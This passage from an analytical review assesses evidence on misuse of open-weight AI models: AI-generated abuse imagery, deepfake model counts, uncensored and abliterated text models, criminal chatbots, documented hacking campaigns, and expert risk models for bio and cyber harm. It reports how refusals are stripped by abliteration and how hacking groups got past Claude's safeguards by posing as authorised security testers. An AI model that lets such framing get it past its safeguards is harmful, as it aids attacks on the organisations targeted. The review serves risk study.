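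Most threat reports come from companies that sell closed models and compete with open-weight developers. Wright (2026) argues in *AI’s ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* that fears about open weights have at least as much to do with winning the AI race at home as with safety. This competition is a reason to look for outside evidence when a company describes the dangers of a rival's model, though not a reason to disbelieve its account of abuse on its own service.

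### Child sexual abuse imagery

The best evidence of real misuse concerns sexual imagery. *Harm without limits* (2026) is a report by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity whose analysts may legally view and assess child sexual abuse material. In 2025 they assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic depictions of such abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before, and the analysts placed 65% of the videos in the most severe legal category.

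How fast the problem is growing depends on what is counted. The number of videos rose about 260-fold. Reports to the hotline that contained realistic AI-generated material rose by 154%, from 193 to 491 (The Independent, *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026), though a single report can contain many items. Desmarais (2026), in *‘Infinite violations’*, puts the increase in imagery at only 14%. If that figure covers images and videos together, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600.

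Offenders probably did not actually make a third fewer still images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* page warns that the video total depends partly on where analysts search and what the public reports. It also notes that many more open video models became available in 2025, which probably explains part of the rise in videos. The increase from 13 to 3,443 videos is too large to be explained away by changes in search habits, but the exact multiple is a poor measure of the real growth.

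The evidence that open models are responsible comes mainly from offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for this material because they run on the offender's machine with no moderation. Its analysts have seen offenders on dark web forums warn each other that cloud services might identify them, and some forums ban people who try to use such services. In December 2025, the analysts found 202 custom models on one forum, some of which reproduced the likeness of known abuse victims or child actors.

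These observations are relevant to marginal risk because they suggest what offenders would do without open models. A closed model is a poor substitute for someone whose main concern is staying anonymous. However, offenders on these forums may be unusually careful, and people who use commercial services have less reason to discuss them there. The IWF also found abuse imagery on commercial chatbot sites. Its evidence is therefore stronger for organised, technically minded offenders than for others.

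The IWF's count is almost certainly too low. Offenders share models through encrypted networks and keep them on offline devices, where analysts cannot look. Analysts can also count an item only if they recognise it as artificial. Desmarais reports that they look for obvious mistakes, but the IWF says some items are so realistic that analysts can identify them as artificial only because they know the victim and know the event never happened. Analysts who rely on spotting mistakes will miss more items as image models improve.

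### Deepfake models on public sites

Some of the models that produce sexual images of adults are on public websites, which are easier to survey than offenders' forums. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted models that produce deepfakes, which are realistic artificial images of identifiable people. They started with Civitai, a site for sharing image models, where uploaders can tag a model "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 the site had 34,439 models with that tag, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Most were small add-ons that a user combines with a general image model to reproduce one person's face and body. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

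Hawkins and colleagues then looked more closely at versions of two open image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out rarely used versions and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. About 2,080 were for making deepfakes, and 96% of those depicted women.

It is less clear how many of these models people use for sexual images. For ethical reasons, the researchers made no images, so they judged each model by its name, tags and description. Among the celebrity models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy", but fewer than 1% had an explicit tag such as "nude". Civitai prohibits sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders have a reason to avoid explicit tags. The true share used for sexual images could be far above 14.5%, but it can't be determined from the tags.

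It is similarly hard to estimate harm from download counts. The average celebrity model had about 430 downloads, and each could lead to thousands of images or none. Data from public sites also leaves out the worst material. Hawkins and colleagues found no models for photorealistic images of children on Civitai, which reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for abuse material. The IWF found its 202 models on a single hidden forum.

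The study offers a rare view of uploads before and after a model release. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. By December, 44% of the sampled Flux add-ons uploaded to Civitai were for deepfakes. Some uploaders may have switched from Stable Diffusion, but switching alone would not have raised the total. This is decent evidence that a better open model increased the supply of deepfake models, although the site was growing anyway and nobody has a comparable count of the resulting images or victims.

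### Why images are easier to attribute

With sexual imagery, the model's output is itself harmful, so a hotline analyst who has an image has direct evidence of the harm. Malware advice, by contrast, takes several more steps to damage a computer. According to the IWF, some image files also contain metadata naming the model, software and add-ons that produced them, although offenders can remove it.

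Custom models also leave evidence. An add-on works only with the general model it was trained for, so its page on a hosting site usually identifies that model. The add-on's name often identifies the victim. Text leaves no equivalent evidence, because a phishing email written by an open-weight model looks much like one written by a closed model or a person.

### Counting uncensored text models

Most of what researchers know about the misuse of open text models starts with counts of "uncensored" versions, which do not refuse harmful requests, and these counts differ widely. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) draws on thousands of Hugging Face listings. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) started with about 1,200 known examples and used the ancestry that uploaders declare on each model's page to find their descendants, reasoning that these are probably uncensored too.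 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched for keywords and had GPT-5 classify the results.

Two news reports give more recent numbers. The US public radio station WYSU (2026) carried a report on models whose refusals had been removed by abliteration. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted models with any of three tags that indicate missing safeguards.

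| Source | Date of the data | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 2025 | Listings of modified models | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | Up to March 2025 | Models with no effective refusals | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
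| WYSU | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with one of three tags | Over 6,500 |

Repackaging explains much of the difference between the counts. People compress a model so that it will run on a home computer, and each compressed version gets its own page. Compressed copies make up 75% of the models that Lin and colleagues found. The remaining 2,950 or so are close in number to the 3,471 originals in the later count by 10a Labs. Hugging Face therefore appears to have had a few thousand distinct uncensored models by early 2026, and several times as many pages offering them.

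The number of uncensored models is growing quickly. The report that WYSU carried put the number of abliterated models at about 600 in 2024, a tenth of the figure for May 2026. According to 10a Labs, growth accelerated in November 2025, when an automated tool let people remove a model's refusals with a single command. People published about 89 original uncensored models a month before then and about 338 a month afterwards.

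Uncensored models mostly behave as advertised. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful requests to each of 84 uncensored models. The models answered 69% of the requests, compared with 23% for 22 ordinary models. The researchers scored the answers by keyword matching, which tends to overstate compliance. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found a similar gap in a test of 20 modified models.

Deleting a model from one site has limited effect. Lin and colleagues found copies of a third of the models they studied on five other hosting platforms. 10a Labs found that three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies. A hosting site could therefore remove many at once, but anyone who had already downloaded them could upload them again. Hugging Face bans models designed for malicious hacking, and in October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator advertised for that purpose. Stokel-Walker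 reports that another version by the same creator, with the model's safeguards removed, was still available in November.

### What the downloads hide

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model, which implies about 179 million in total. But only 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads, and the ten most popular accounted for nearly half of the total.

Five of those ten, with about 50 million downloads between them, are base models such as Mistral-7B and GPT-J, which were never trained to refuse requests. Counting them as uncensored is reasonable when assessing what a misuser could obtain. But developers download base models to build all kinds of products, so these downloads are a very poor measure of demand for models without safeguards. One person or automated program can also download the same model many times.

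Uploaders' stated purposes are more informative. They advertised 3,446 of the 11,598 models for sexual or other adult role-play and 413 for offensive security. Criminals may use the offensive security models, but so may people hired by companies to attack their networks and report the weaknesses.

Counting applications that use these models comes one step closer to measuring actual use. 10a Labs found 1,643 on the software-sharing site GitHub and classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. A year earlier, Lin and colleagues found 229 such applications and had two security professionals read them. The professionals judged most to be benign and 14, or 6%, to be malicious, all of them for adult role-play or storytelling. The difference could reflect a real change, but the two teams also used different criteria for "malicious". 10a Labs relied on an AI classifier that nobody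 had checked against human judgements, so its 25% is best treated as a rough guess.

Growth in applications also differed from growth in the supply of models. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, and the rise began months before the single-command tool appeared. 10a Labs links the rise to Ollama, which had made uncensored models much easier to install. If that is right, the number of available models is a poor measure of even the trend in their use.

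### Criminal tools

Criminals build products on open models. WormGPT, a chatbot advertised to criminals as having no restrictions, reportedly ran on GPT-J, which had no safeguards to remove and was far weaker than the open models of 2026. WormGPT's existence shows that there was demand for a model that never refuses, but it doesn't show that customers achieved much with it.

Lin and colleagues searched three large underground forums and found 32 listings that mentioned uncensored open models. About 60% advertised an application. In the others, experienced members explained how to set up a private equivalent without paying for one. The count is small for forums of this size, but the search used particular model names and may have missed sellers who relabel a free model, since they have every reason to hide its name. Sellers can also claim to use a better model than they do.

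The team identified the underlying models more directly for 52 commercial websites, partly by inspecting network traffic. Thirty-seven of these sites offered adult role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. But 71% of the 52 also let users choose a closed model or an open one with its safeguards in place. Investigators who link a harmful act to one of these sites may still be unable to tell which model the user chose.

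### Attacks in which investigators identified the model

Investigators have named the models used in several hacking campaigns of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises a WIRED article about four groups studied by the security company CrowdStrike. Between May and August, the groups attacked targets including health organisations in Argentina and government bodies in Brazil and Colombia. They mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models, and often got past the safeguards by presenting the work as authorised security testing. CrowdStrike could identify the models because all four groups had left their own servers open to the internet.

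A similar mistake exposed another campaign. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong containing victims' source code and the attackers' logs. The attackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, together with DeepSeek V4-Pro for tasks including reworking exploits and writing phishing pages. Their targets included government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan.

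Other reports describe attackers using DeepSeek. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used it against organisations in Asia. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. BigGo ファイナンス's *中国系国家ハッカー、DeepSeek AI活用で攻撃量が倍増＝研究者* (2026), a Japanese summary of that story, attributes the estimate to the Taiwanese security company TeamT5, which says the groups prefer DeepSeek because it is capable, cheap to run and relatively permissive about hacking. The summary also mentions an autonomous agent using DeepSeek that targeted more than 460 systems. Some of these reports may describe the same attackers, so they should not be counted as separate incidents.

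Some of the doubling could come from closed models or have nothing to do with AI. There was no comparison group of hackers without AI, and according to the same summary, Chinese attackers also use ChatGPT and Claude Code when these are more useful.

Even when a report names an open-weight model, the attack may not have depended on the release of its weights. DeepSeek also sells access to its models through its own servers. A group that paid for this service did not need the weights, and DeepSeek could in principle have monitored or banned it. Few groups could easily run a model as large as V4-Pro themselves, and it is unclear whether the attackers in the Hunt.io case did. This distinction is crucial for marginal risk because withholding the weights would have made no difference to a customer of the service.

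### Comparing open and closed cases

Misuse of closed models is far easier to document. Wright mentions a September 2026 report in which Anthropic said it had detected several people over the previous eight months trying to use Claude to help develop biological weapons or software for conventional weapons. If the same people had used a downloaded model, probably nobody would have noticed.

Comparing the number of known cases is therefore misleading. If investigators detect a share $d_o$ of open-model misuse and $d_c$ of closed-model misuse, then

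$$\frac{\text{true open cases}}{\text{true closed cases}} = \frac{\text{known open cases}}{\text{known closed cases}} \times \frac{d_c}{d_o}.$$

Nobody knows what share of misuse cases investigators detect, and the type of model with fewer known cases could be the one misused more often. For example, if investigators detected 2% of cases involving open models and 20% of those involving closed ones, then 3 known cases with open models and 12 with closed ones would imply true totals of 150 and 60.

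CrowdStrike's four groups are useful evidence because the company found them through servers they had left open, not through the type of model they used. Their heavy use of Claude suggests that some attackers in mid-2026 preferred a closed model with imperfect safeguards to an open model with no safeguards. Four careless groups are too few to generalise from, and TeamT5 describes the opposite preference among Chinese state groups. Still, the cases show that closed models belong in the baseline for hacking, though they hardly belong in it for the offenders the IWF observes.

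### From users to added harm

The harm that an uncensored model adds depends on four quantities that the counts leave almost entirely open:

$$\text{added harm} = N \times m \times a \times h.$$

Here $N$ is the number of people who use the model, $m$ is the share of them who mean to do harm, $a$ is the share of those who could not have done it with another tool, and $h$ is the average harm each of this last group causes. Downloads are a rough guide to $N$, and the advertised purpose of a model or application hints at $m$. Hosting sites provide no information about $a$ or $h$.

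People who make uncensored models argue that $m$ is small. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it simply turns a model into "an answering machine". Security researchers need models that will discuss attacks, novelists want to write violent scenes, and many people dislike being refused. The evidence is consistent with a small $m$, since adult role-play and general chat are far more common among the declared purposes than hacking. There is also a legitimate market. 10a Labs reports that Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored model for its paying customers, and that hobbyists then published 73 repackaged versions of it.

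But a small share of a large number of users can still be many people. If a model has 100,000 users and one in a thousand intends harm, that is 100 people. If 90 of them had an equally good alternative, the model made a difference for 10. Whether 10 matters depends on $h$. The harm may be tolerable if each of them writes abusive messages, and catastrophic if one of them starts an epidemic. When the worst outcomes are severe enough, the typical user is therefore the wrong person to study.

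By the same reasoning, those 10 may not include the most dangerous misusers, who are often skilled enough to remove a model's refusals themselves and so gain little from a ready-made version. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, concedes that determined criminals could do this, but thinks distributing such models to everyone is a different matter. A ready-made version probably makes the most difference to people with harmful aims and little skill. They are also the least likely to be able to turn a model's advice into serious physical harm, though this is less reassuring for hacking and sexual imagery, where the model performs most of the task.

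### Tracing a model's descent

Better tracing methods could at least identify which original release a modified model came from. Lin and colleagues relied on uploaders' declarations, which are often incomplete and sometimes false. Casper and colleagues review technical methods that don't depend on uploaders being honest.

Developers can watermark a model by building a distinctive pattern into its weights or behaviour before release. Watermarks that depend on how the software picks each word don't work for open-weight models, because users can switch them off. Patterns in the weights are harder to remove, but tests suggest that watermarks meant to identify a model's output can become undetectable after ordinary changes such as compression, fine-tuning or merging. This is a serious weakness because three quarters of the uncensored models in one survey were compressed copies.

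Another method, heritage inference, compares the weights of two models to determine whether one descends from the other. It needs no preparation by the developer, so it also works on models that are already public. Comparing two models is cheap, but the number of pairs grows quickly. For $n$ models it is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2},$$

or about 76 million for the 12,360 listings, including merged models and datasets, that 10a Labs collected. Checking each against only 100 well-known originals would take about 1.2 million comparisons. Current methods also struggle with models that have several parents, with models trained on another model's answers, and with uploaders who deliberately disguise where a model came from.

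Heritage inference usually requires the weights. Police could use it on a seized computer, and a hosting site could use it on uploads, but it would not help an investigator who has only a phishing email. Early methods that work from a model's answers alone might help identify the models behind criminal chatbots that hide what they run on. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of 16 prominent open-weight models and found no mention of any tracing method.

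Tracing could be most useful for showing which models misusers switch to. If criminal tools moved to descendants of a new model within weeks of its release, that would suggest the model offered misusers something its predecessors did not. If the tools stayed with old models, the release probably added little for them. Such a study might resemble 10a Labs' count of new uncensored listings, in which the share of Chinese models, mostly Alibaba's Qwen, rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025. 10a Labs attributes the rise mainly to Qwen's wide availability, and a count of uploads cannot show whether any criminals made the same switch.

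## Expert forecasts and risk models

None of the evidence so far measures harm directly. A developer may know that a model completes three in ten attacks on a simulated network without knowing how many extra attacks to expect next year. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that no cybersecurity benchmark at the time linked its scores to concrete threats, such as a model that could carry out a ransomware attack by itself. Benchmark scores don't measure how many people want to attack, how often they try or how much damage a successful attack does. Risk models combine test results with estimates of these quantities, and most of the estimates are expert judgement.

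### Calculating expected harm

For one type of attack over one year, the simplest risk model is

$$H = N \times w \times p \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of people with the means to attempt the attack, $w$ the share who try, $p$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $D$ the average damage from a success. With subscript 1 for the release and 0 for no release, the marginal risk is

$$\Delta H = N \times D \times (w_1 p_1 - w_0 p_0).$$

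This version assumes the release changes neither $N$ nor $D$, although a better model could also let attackers reach richer targets. $p_0$ should account for the attacker's other tools, including older open models.

Suppose that 100,000 people have the means to carry out an attack, one in 10,000 of them tries each year, and a successful attack does $50 million of damage. Attempts succeed 2% of the time without the new model and 5% with it. Ten attempts a year then cause an average of $10 million of damage without the release and $25 million with it, so the release adds $15 million. If the easier attack also leads 50% more people to try, there are 15 attempts, the total rises to $37.5 million, and the release adds $27.5 million. Testing the model would not reveal the five extra attempts, which nearly double the damage the release adds.

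### Which guess matters most

In the example with ten attempts a year, the margin rises from $15 million to $150 million if the share who try is really one in 1,000. It falls to $1.5 million if the share is one in 100,000, although the model's test scores are the same in all three cases.

A tenfold error in any of the four inputs would move the total by the same amount, so the input most worth measuring is the one that analysts know least about. Suppose the plausible range for each input runs from the best guess divided by $k$ to the best guess multiplied by $k$. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal (symmetrical when expressed as multiples), the factor $K$ by which the whole estimate is uncertain is given by

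$$\log K = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (\log k_i)^2}.$$

With the invented ranges below, $K$ is about 22. The last column shows what $K$ would be if a study removed all uncertainty about one input.

| Input | Uncertain by a factor of | $K$ if this input were known exactly |
|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 2 | 20 |
| Share who try | 10 | 8 |
| Gain in the chance of success | 3 | 18 |
| Damage per success | 5 | 14 |

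Given these numbers, perfect knowledge of intent would narrow the estimate a great deal, but researchers can't study intent by experiment. They can study uplift that way, but even a perfect trial would barely narrow the estimate.

Uplift trials matter more for estimating how many times larger the risk becomes. If the release doesn't change how many people try, $N$, $w$ and $D$ cancel and the ratio is $p_1/p_0$, or 2.5 in the example. Forecasters who disagree widely about the level of a risk can therefore agree fairly well about how much a model multiplies it.

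### Two estimates for biology

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a model of this kind for attacks by one to five people acting on their own. It has six inputs: the number of people, the share able to make a virus, the share who would get past other obstacles such as law enforcement, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. Righetti estimated most of them separately for biologists with doctorates, science and engineering graduates, and everyone else.

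In the main AI scenario, a trial shows that models enable another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The models also help write attack plans that experts judge satisfactory. The number of people who can do the technical work rises from 89,000 to 981,000. Righetti also assumes that the share of graduates who would try doubles from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

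The 90% range around that first figure is 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of 70, which is much larger than the roughly sevenfold increase in risk in the AI scenario. Righetti had six experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) review the analysis and give their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% for the first figure and 0.6% for the AI scenario. This supports the estimated ratio, though people who have just read someone else's estimate tend to stay close to it.

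Models from mid-2025 probably fell short of Righetti's threshold of 10 percentage points. In the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the upper end of the 95% interval for the effect of model access was 6.9 percentage points. But the trial used harmless tasks that cover only part of the process.

The other approach is to ask experts about the outcome directly, without decomposing the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then assuming that AI had reached various capabilities.

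| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the middle two rows, the median estimate for half of all non-experts making a live virus is slightly lower than the one for a high score on a written test, even though the first result seems far more alarming. Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point in this survey probably mean little.

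The last row matters most for open-weight models. Based on the differences between the medians, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This figure covers two safeguards together. One requires the leading models to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and the other requires companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Screening would also hinder someone using an open-weight model, so the 0.4% does not estimate the effect of closing the weights alone.

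### From hacking benchmarks to probabilities

The most detailed attempt to turn benchmark scores into harm comes from SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model has the same four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success is a product over the steps of the attack,

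$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B),$$

where $s_i$ means that step $i$ succeeds and $B$ is the model's benchmark result. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do.

For the baseline, the researchers used crime data and case studies from before AI was much help to attackers. They then ranked the tasks in two benchmarks by difficulty: Cybench, which has 40 hacking competition problems, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. For each step, an expert read a task and estimated how often attackers would succeed with an AI that could solve it and everything easier, giving a range and a level of confidence. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew values from these ranges many thousands of times to produce a distribution of annual losses.

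Multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes the result sensitive to small changes in each one. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 7.8% of the time. If AI raises each step to 70%, the total more than doubles, to 16.8%. An expert who overestimates every step by ten percentage points would produce the same increase even if AI had no effect.

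Collecting expert estimates is also slow. One ransomware model required 50 estimates from each expert. The researchers approached 43 experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only that scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human experts' estimates. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Some of the human answers were also flawed. One expert estimated a risk factor with AI at a third of its baseline value, apparently having ignored the baseline, and another gave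 the same answer for every task regardless of difficulty.

The AI of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced them in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the reductions partly to the simulated experts' view that current tools would hinder a skilled attacker, and partly to the experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline had, which excluded the largest losses and lowered the average. The second cause is an artefact, and the reductions illustrate why Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

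The risk models also use just two benchmarks to represent every skill an attacker needs, including social engineering, which neither benchmark tests. In the online discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about this work, the SaferAI side conceded that this was probably the main limitation. Krys, one of the SaferAI researchers, thought the biggest drawback was that the models are static, so they don't capture how attackers and defenders would change their behaviour after the first such attack.

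### Does any model estimate the effect of an open release?

SaferAI's models don't, because they assume that attackers already have full use of the AI, whether by jailbreaking a closed model or by modifying an open one. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for access later. If $U$ is the extra harm when every attacker has full access, and $a$ is the share who actually get it, the effect of opening the weights would be

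$$(a_{\text{open}} - a_{\text{closed}}) \times U.$$

If 95% of attackers could get and run an open model and 60% could jailbreak an equally capable closed one, the open release would add 35% of $U$. Jailbreak tests and hardware costs would help estimate both shares, but SaferAI left the factor out because jailbreaks still worked on leading closed models.

The closest thing to an estimate for open release is *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026). Worms are programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. Halstead and Righetti consider worms that destroy or encrypt data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya. They estimate that in 2017 WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both worms relied on exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti argue that such "elite exploits", which take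 over widely used software without the victim doing anything, are the main bottleneck.

One survey asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, 17 to 21 people per round, about a world in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit within three months. By default, the AI model has open weights and no safeguards. The median expert put the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41%, and the median superforecaster put it at 15%. The two groups nearly agreed on how much the risk would rise, to 3.5 times the baseline for the experts and 3 times for the superforecasters.

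Respondents then compared open release with two alternatives. In one, the model stays closed, refuses requests for exploits and is protected against jailbreaks. In the other, major software companies and vetted security researchers get the unrestricted model four months before its weights become public. The median respondent in both groups expected either policy to reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed sharply about how much, and some expected hardly any effect. They thought a closed model's safeguards would stop mainly less skilled attackers. Many worried that sophisticated groups would steal the weights, and some doubted that defenders could patch enough in four months.

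That comparison isolates the release decision, since these safeguards depend on keeping the weights closed. But it relies on about 20 people's judgement of a hypothetical model, and its baseline is a world without further AI progress. It doesn't estimate how much risk one more open release adds when similar open models already exist, which is the usual situation for a developer.

### How the forecasts have held up

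Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Most participants in the biology survey expected AI to match the top virologists after 2030, but a comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. In the worm survey, the median forecasts for AI help with elite exploits were around 2030. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos a few months after that survey closed, and Halstead and Righetti now call those dates conservative. They find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would meet their condition. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber ranges, so such a model may already exist. Determining whether it meets the condition would require a trial with moderately skilled hackers.

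The biological risk is not necessarily 1.5% now, even though the condition attached to that forecast has been met.

The experts were probably imagining AI from the 2030s that would also be better at everything else, but o3 passed the test without those other abilities.

A later survey supports this reading. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 people after o3 had passed the test. The median estimate of the probability of an outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the definition of an outbreak was slightly broader and explicitly included laboratory accidents. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

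The same people also predicted the result of the laboratory trial, but this time they greatly overestimated how much models would help novices.

| Group | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success, with models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, although the groups were small. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

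Their answers about future trials also contain a hidden risk model. If models raised novices' success from 5% to 25%, the median estimate of outbreak risk would go from 0.3% to 0.7%. In the simple product, five times the success means five times the harm. Suppose instead that only a share $f$ of the risk depends on novices' skill. Then

$$1 - f + 5f = \frac{0.7}{0.3},$$

which gives an $f$ of about a third. Their estimate of 1.3% for a success rate of 50% implies nearly the same share. The forecasters apparently think most of the risk comes from accidents and from people who are already skilled, so even a large uplift for novices multiplies only part of it.

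Asking experts about the outcome directly can produce inconsistent estimates, although a commenter on SaferAI's post guessed that it would work better than any decomposition. In the worm survey, experts' answers to one question implied baseline damages of $2.4 billion a year from the first major worm, while their answers to another put the total from all worms at about $15 billion. These figures are hard to reconcile because the largest worms should account for most of the damage. The historical average is around $1 billion, and Halstead and Righetti themselves find the higher figure implausible.

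### Why use such rough numbers?

Before any of these surveys, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, called existing research on the subject nascent and often speculative. Nuclear engineers, who have estimated the chance of rare disasters since the 1970s, can list most of the ways a reactor might fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose AI system, and that researchers have not agreed on how to validate a risk model.

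Defenders of the method reply that developers make these judgements anyway. A company that publishes a model's weights has in effect decided that the added harm is tolerable, even if it never quantifies that harm. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, a term it does not define. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), several companies use models of cyber threats in their risk management. Murray and colleagues add that explicit estimates show experts exactly where they disagree. Righetti put his model online so that readers can change the inputs.

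The forecast probabilities are almost impossible to check. If the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of a decade without one is 97%. If the annual risk is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%, so a decade without an epidemic would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

The inputs are easier to check, as the laboratory trial showed. Parry and colleagues' respondents have already forecast the results of a repeat trial. They expect 7% of novices using 2026 models to complete the core tasks, and 11% of those using 2030 models.
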